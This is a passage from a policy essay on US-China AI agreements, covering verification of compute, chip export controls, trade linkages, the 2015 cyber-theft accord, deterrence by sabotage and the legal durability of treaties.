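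Financial auditing shows when Beijing will open private companies' records. For more than a decade, it prevented American regulators from fully inspecting the Chinese accounting firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law under which these companies could lose their American listings. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent about two months in Hong Kong reviewing the files of two firms. In December, their agency announced that it had received complete access for the first time. Beijing gave way when refusing put the listings at risk and the inspectors' task was narrow. AI records would be far more sensitive, but an agreement could also combine a penalty for refusal with narrow inspections.

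Some Chinese scholars are working on verification. Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November. The paper argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. It is evidence that experts in both countries can discuss the subject together, but not that Beijing would admit inspectors.

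### Would the checks expose secrets?

A government might sign an agreement mainly to get its engineers into the other side's data centres. Inspectors could learn how a company arranges its chips, and a monitoring device could contain a hidden transmitter. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would risk leaking sensitive information. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspections would endanger companies' secrets and its own defence work.

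Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can get the answers they need without seeing the company's files. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the company's messages go only to a secure facility, and the inspectors learn whether the records match. Baker and colleagues would let both sides examine the blueprints of every monitoring device and take apart a random sample. The company would control what information leaves the shared facility, while the inspectors would control the computers inside.

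The reply is convincing for model weights, since a facility that can send out only a few words cannot leak a file of many gigabytes. It is less convincing for the number and location of chips, which inspectors must know to track the chips. This information reveals a country's capability as well as its conduct. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this gave each side a list of targets. But both countries had many warheads that could survive an attack, whereas a country's best AI chips may sit in a few large buildings.

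The two governments could reduce the exposure by starting with narrow claims. A company might prove that one model had passed an agreed test without declaring its other work. That would be enough to verify some conditional limits on release. A cap on all training requires a nearly complete account of each country's chips, so stricter limits require each side to disclose more.

### Would the checks come too late?

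The objection about timing has more force. The strongest technical layers need years of work, while the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could be months away. Chips are also spreading, and the compute needed for a dangerous model is falling. By 2030, a cluster too small for inspectors to detect may be able to do what required 100,000 chips in 2026.

Baker and colleagues agree that no fixed limit on compute can work forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for governments to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has those capabilities. On this view, checks that worked for only five years would still be worth having, but they would be less valuable to those who think, as Scher and colleagues do, that a halt may have to last for decades.

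Governments could also begin before every layer is ready, using chip counts, cameras, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, then add sensors and network taps as these are shown to work. Inspectors would miss some violations at first, but a government planning a secret project would not know which ones. The early system would be best at detecting large projects, which for now are the most likely to produce the most capable models.

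The two governments can do much of the preparation without an agreement. Each can require its own companies to register their chips, and can test monitoring devices in its own data centres. Very little money has gone into this work so far. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one leading type of secure monitoring device, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, the 100,000 chips in the example would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

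Registering chips is the most urgent of these steps because a factory can record a new chip in seconds, but an inspector may never find one that disappeared years ago.

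## Export controls, trade and the means of keeping a deal

Inspectors can report that a government is breaking an AI agreement but cannot make it stop. A court is unlikely to help, because the International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only with their consent, and neither the United States nor China would let foreign judges rule on its AI laboratories. An agreement would therefore last only as long as each government expected to lose by breaking it.

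Governments can make a deal more likely to hold in four main ways. Under reciprocity, each side complies only while the other does. With linked rewards, a government that cheats also loses something outside the agreement, such as low tariffs. Penalties, such as sanctions, can leave a government that cheats worse off than if there had been no deal. Domestic law can make the agreement binding on a country's own companies and officials. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an AI agreement would need very strong enforcement, perhaps even against small breaches. They found few concrete proposals and offer severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

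Suppose that, in the worked example of the repeated race, the deal also brings each country trade benefits worth L a round, which end when its rival discovers any cheating after k rounds. If d is the weight a government gives to the next round, the condition for cooperation changes from d^k ≥ 2/5.6 to d^k ≥ 2/(5.6 + L). Without trade benefits, if cheating takes twelve monthly rounds to discover, a perfectly patient government will cooperate only if the chance of the contest ending each month is no more than about 8%. Trade benefits of 4.4 a round raise that limit to about 12.5%. Trade can therefore partly make up for weak inspections, provided that the rival would really cut it off, even though doing so would hurt both countries.

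### Four years of chip controls

Computing power is the most valuable thing Washington can offer or withhold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, imposed broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has revised them repeatedly, often to close loopholes that companies had found.

| Date | American decision | Response |
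|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that combine high processing power with fast connections to other chips | Nvidia sells China versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricts those versions too, and requires licences for many more countries | Nvidia designs the weaker H20, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Adds controls on fast memory and chipmaking equipment | Beijing bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
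| April to August 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, then grants them for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases |
| December 2025 | Trump offers to license the stronger H200 for 25% of the revenue | Chinese companies place few orders |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips in other countries | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the 2023 revision of US export controls replaced connection speed with performance density, or processing power per unit of chip area, as a test for restricting chips. The revision did not expressly mention rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers who could not buy the chips themselves.

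The rule of 16 November 2026 targets this trade. Under its main provision, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give a company based in China, or owned by a China-based company, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

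The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the training speed assumed earlier, these would need about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, five months to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing abroad for experiments, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023. Yet when it published that year's rules, BIS was still asking the public to comment on the risks of rented computing. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and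 had supported a bill to extend its authority.

The effect of the controls on China's total computing power is hard to measure because it depends on smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei's own production as well as sales. Chinese developers have complained of a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, gives more weight to money. He told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that leading Chinese companies were much more financially constrained than American ones, with OpenAI valued at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

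Chinese models stayed within months of American ones through several rounds of controls. China might have caught up without the controls, so this does not show that they failed. The gaps in the rules clearly mattered, because DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. It is too early to judge the November rule, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

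### Bargaining strength or a trap

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls preserve the American lead that makes bargaining possible. A lead gives Washington room to slow down, and Beijing has more reason to negotiate if Washington has something China wants. Bessent, who wants to keep the lead, said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, The Straits Times reported.

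The argument against the controls is that they convince Beijing that every American proposal for limits has the same purpose as the controls. Sullivan's account of Chinese officials who see such proposals as a trap carries some weight because it counts against a policy he helped design. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, he said in a speech that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A Chinese official who read that speech would reasonably ask whether a cap on training was meant to prevent a catastrophe or to preserve the lead.

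Chinese officials also have a reason to exaggerate their suspicion, because doing so strengthens their case for getting chips in return. But their public complaints have been consistent. After the November rule, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

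Both arguments can be right, because a restriction gives Washington bargaining strength only if it is willing to lift it. If nothing China does about AI safety would change the controls, Beijing gains nothing by cooperating and can fairly conclude that the aim is to keep it behind. Washington has not publicly named an AI commitment that would earn China better chips. It could make such an offer without giving up its lead, for example by licensing chips one generation behind the best for data centres that admit inspectors.

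The offer may also be losing value. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Beijing is discouraging purchases to help Huawei, licences for older chips will gain the United States little in return. But Beijing's anger over remote access suggests that it still values the best American chips.

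### Trading chips and minerals for commitments on AI

The two governments have already traded relief from export controls for access to minerals. Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended new restrictions on rare earths for a year, and Washington halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. Washington also suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). American officials had said the rule closed a security loophole, so suspending it showed Beijing that such rules were negotiable.

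An older case linked technology to safety more directly. The Reagan administration signed an agreement on civilian nuclear energy with China in 1985, but Congress blocked exports under it until a president certified that China was meeting conditions on the spread of nuclear weapons. President Clinton did so in January 1998, after Beijing had promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran. An American company later sold China four reactors. Certification took more than twelve years, even though China wanted the technology, the conditions were specific, and an American law tied the two together.

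An exchange for AI could match larger rewards to more demanding commitments.

| Commitment by both countries | What Washington could offer | What Beijing could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff the incident channel and answer every message | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test frontier models before release and exchange results | Licences for Chinese companies to rent more computing abroad | Rare earth licences that last for years |
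| Register advanced chips and admit inspectors | Sales of better chips to inspected data centres | A permanent end to the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| Limit training runs | Lower tariffs for as long as the limit holds | Lower tariffs for as long as the limit holds |

The incident channel carries no reward because it has to keep working when trade relations are bad. For the other commitments, a reward delivered month by month is better than one delivered all at once. If Washington sells China chips that work for five years and discovers cheating after one, China can still use them for the other four. If Washington instead licenses a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia, it can withdraw the licence, and the data centre's operator can record how the company uses the chips. The November rule already provides for licences, so it could be the basis of a bargain. Mint reports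 that the Treasury, Bessent's own department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, so the bodies that wrote it can also negotiate. The rule is still provisional, and the government is taking comments on it until 19 January.

Minerals give Beijing similar influence because factories constantly need new supplies, but that influence shrinks as buyers find alternatives. American companies caught in the tariff conflict of 2018 and 2019 took an average of three years to find a new Asian supplier, according to research cited in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Many companies that have switched may not go back. Each threat to cut off supplies gives more buyers a reason to look elsewhere, just as each chip control gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei.

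The truce is also a weak basis for a safety agreement. In September the two governments extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent was satisfied with China's purchases of soybeans but not of other farm goods. Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* quotes Einar Tangen, an analyst in Beijing, calling the extension "a temporary sandbag". If the truce lapses, Chinese export controls return automatically, as The Conversation's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) noted before the extension. An automatic penalty is credible because nobody has to decide to impose it, but a dispute over farm goods could trigger this one even if both countries were keeping all their promises about AI.

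If each two-month extension had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the truce would have a 53% chance of surviving six renewals, or one year. That is about a 5% chance of collapse each month. If an AI deal ended whenever the truce did, the 12.5% in the worked example would fall back to about 8%, and linking the deal to trade would have brought no benefit. It would be safer to attach AI commitments to their own rewards, such as particular computing licences, and leave soybeans out of the deal.

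So far, both governments have kept chip disputes from ending the truce. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that on 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. This restraint is encouraging, though Beijing may only be waiting to see whether Washington enforces the rule before it responds.

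### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried a technology agreement backed mainly by a threat. In September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and they set up two high-level groups and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

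The pressure had built up over two years. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacking. By September, shortly before Xi's state visit, newspapers were reporting that US officials had prepared sanctions against Chinese targets, and Obama said publicly that the measures would put "significant strains" on the relationship if the problem continued.

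The best data on what followed come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 262 break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China, and 182 of those break-ins were into American networks. Active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that John Carlin, the Justice Department's national security chief, had confirmed a change.

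But roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the presidents announced the agreement, according to FireEye's figures. In The Cipher Brief, FireEye reported more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement and a handful afterward. It also found that 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

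The indictments and the threat of sanctions are one explanation for the decline. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* pointed out that it began in mid-2014, just after the indictments, and steepened in July 2015. FireEye gives at least as much weight to changes inside China. Xi was bringing military hacking under central command, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment to steal for private clients. The hackers may also have become harder to catch, in which case part of the decline was only in the break-ins FireEye could detect. The data cannot separate these causes because they all operated at the same time.

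The improvement did not last. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated. The following month the Justice Department charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies in at least a dozen countries. American officials said this violated the 2015 commitment, but Beijing denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, and Beijing had less to lose from another American penalty.

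The most useful lesson for AI is that the threat influenced Beijing while it was specific and close, but the agreement contained nothing to renew it. The agreement set no penalty for a breach and appointed nobody to rule on one. Its central term was also vague. FireEye noted that stolen navigation technology could serve an army or a company, so a government could break the rule and plausibly claim to have kept it. An AI agreement that banned training "for military advantage" would have the same weakness. It helped in the 2015 case that private companies could measure compliance from their customers' networks, which gave both governments evidence that did not come from an intelligence agency.

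### Threats against dangerous projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on a much more dangerous penalty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a country close to building an AI system powerful enough to dominate others would face sabotage by its rivals, through covert action or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical force. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from racing toward such a system. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, comparable to nuclear deterrence, and are not calling for attacks.

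This kind of restraint is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. In the worked example, a country gains by racing against a careful rival because it expects 8 instead of 6. That gain would disappear if there were a 36% chance that the rival would stop the project and return both countries to the 2.4 each expects when both race.

The rival must also be willing to act, and this is the weakest part of the threat. A careful country that does nothing about a racing rival expects a payoff of 0.4. If it disables the project, it expects 2.4 unless the attack leads to war. If war is as bad as the other catastrophes in the example (−30), attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of war is below about 6%. The racing country knows that few leaders could be that confident when both sides have nuclear weapons.

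Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies will probably become better at resisting cyberattacks and sabotage, perhaps with help from their own models, which would leave missiles as the remaining threat. One side might also strike the wrong data centre because the other had started to hide its work. Deterrence also fails if an important decision-maker does not believe in it. Even if it worked, it would only buy time, because algorithms would keep improving. They think the extra time could help negotiators but the hostility might prevent most cooperation, and they are undecided about whether governments should pursue deterrence.

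Sanctions and the loss of computing licences are weaker penalties, but governments can impose them gradually and reverse them after a mistake. This matters a great deal when evidence of cheating is uncertain, as it usually would be.

### Which agreements survive a change of government

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an agreement made now would then need the support of a president who did not negotiate it. The agreement's legal form affects how easily that president could abandon it.

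| Form | Who approves it in Washington | How a later president can leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | The president | By ignoring it | The 2015 agreement on hacking |
| Executive agreement | The president | Usually by giving notice | The Paris Agreement, which the United States has joined twice and left twice |
| Agreement approved by an ordinary law | The president and a majority in both houses of Congress | Usually by giving notice, though only Congress can repeal the law | The 1972 agreement with Moscow that froze numbers of missile launchers |
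| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, by giving notice | The INF Treaty, in force from 1988 to 2019 |

So far, the United States and China have made no agreement on AI more formal than a leaders' statement. Such statements are quick to make, but a new president can drop them without notice. Regulations are not much more durable. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in its last days in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that spring that it would not enforce the rule, and a new rule in November formally removed it.

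Treaties are hard to make because they need 67 Senate votes if every senator takes part, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 and New START by 71 to 26, but in 1999 a majority voted against the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and Trump did from the INF Treaty in 2019. Still, the INF Treaty lasted through parts of six presidencies, probably because the long debate gave both parties a stake in it and the inspections gave the armed forces a reason to keep it.

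A president might not be able to agree to a cap on training AI models without Congress. An American law on arms control requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that obliges the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Members of Congress could argue that this requirement covers a cap on training, though it clearly doesn't cover a warning channel or an exchange of test methods. An agreement approved by ordinary law seems the best fit for a cap, because it can include the rules that companies must follow and needs only simple majorities, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold.

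The legal form of an agreement matters less in China, because the Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies important treaties. Xi has had no term limit since 2018, so a change of leader is less likely to end an agreement soon, but no Chinese court or opposition party could hold him to it. China's leaders would keep an agreement for as long as they thought it useful, so continuing rewards matter more than legal form.

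### What would bind the companies

A promise between presidents would not stop OpenAI or Google from training a model. Export law gives the US government strong powers over sales abroad, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations, but no federal statute clearly lets it cap a training run inside the United States. If officials stretched an old law to cover one, companies could challenge them in court, and the challenge might begin with doubts like those about the remote-access rule. Congress would therefore need to pass a law. It could make the limits apply only while the president certifies that China is enforcing equivalent ones, which would address the complaint that only Americans would obey. The condition on the 1985 nuclear agreement worked similarly.

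Beijing can restrain a company much faster than Washington can. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. It could probably stop a training run in the same way, using its existing powers over AI services and data. Foreigners would find it harder to tell whether it had done so, since it can give such orders privately and rarely has to defend them in an independent court. Publishing its rules and penalties would help Beijing convince Washington that it had restrained its companies.

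Companies that operate in both countries may also break one government's law by obeying the other's. American officials warned at the end of November that China could use new regulations to seize the assets of companies that complied with American sanctions or export controls, and might stop some of their staff from leaving the country (Sky News Arabia, 2026). Beijing replied that the regulations did not target any particular country. For an AI agreement to work, each government would have to promise not to punish companies for carrying it out. Otherwise, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia that cut off a Chinese customer for exceeding a training limit might keep its supply of American chips but lose its property in China.
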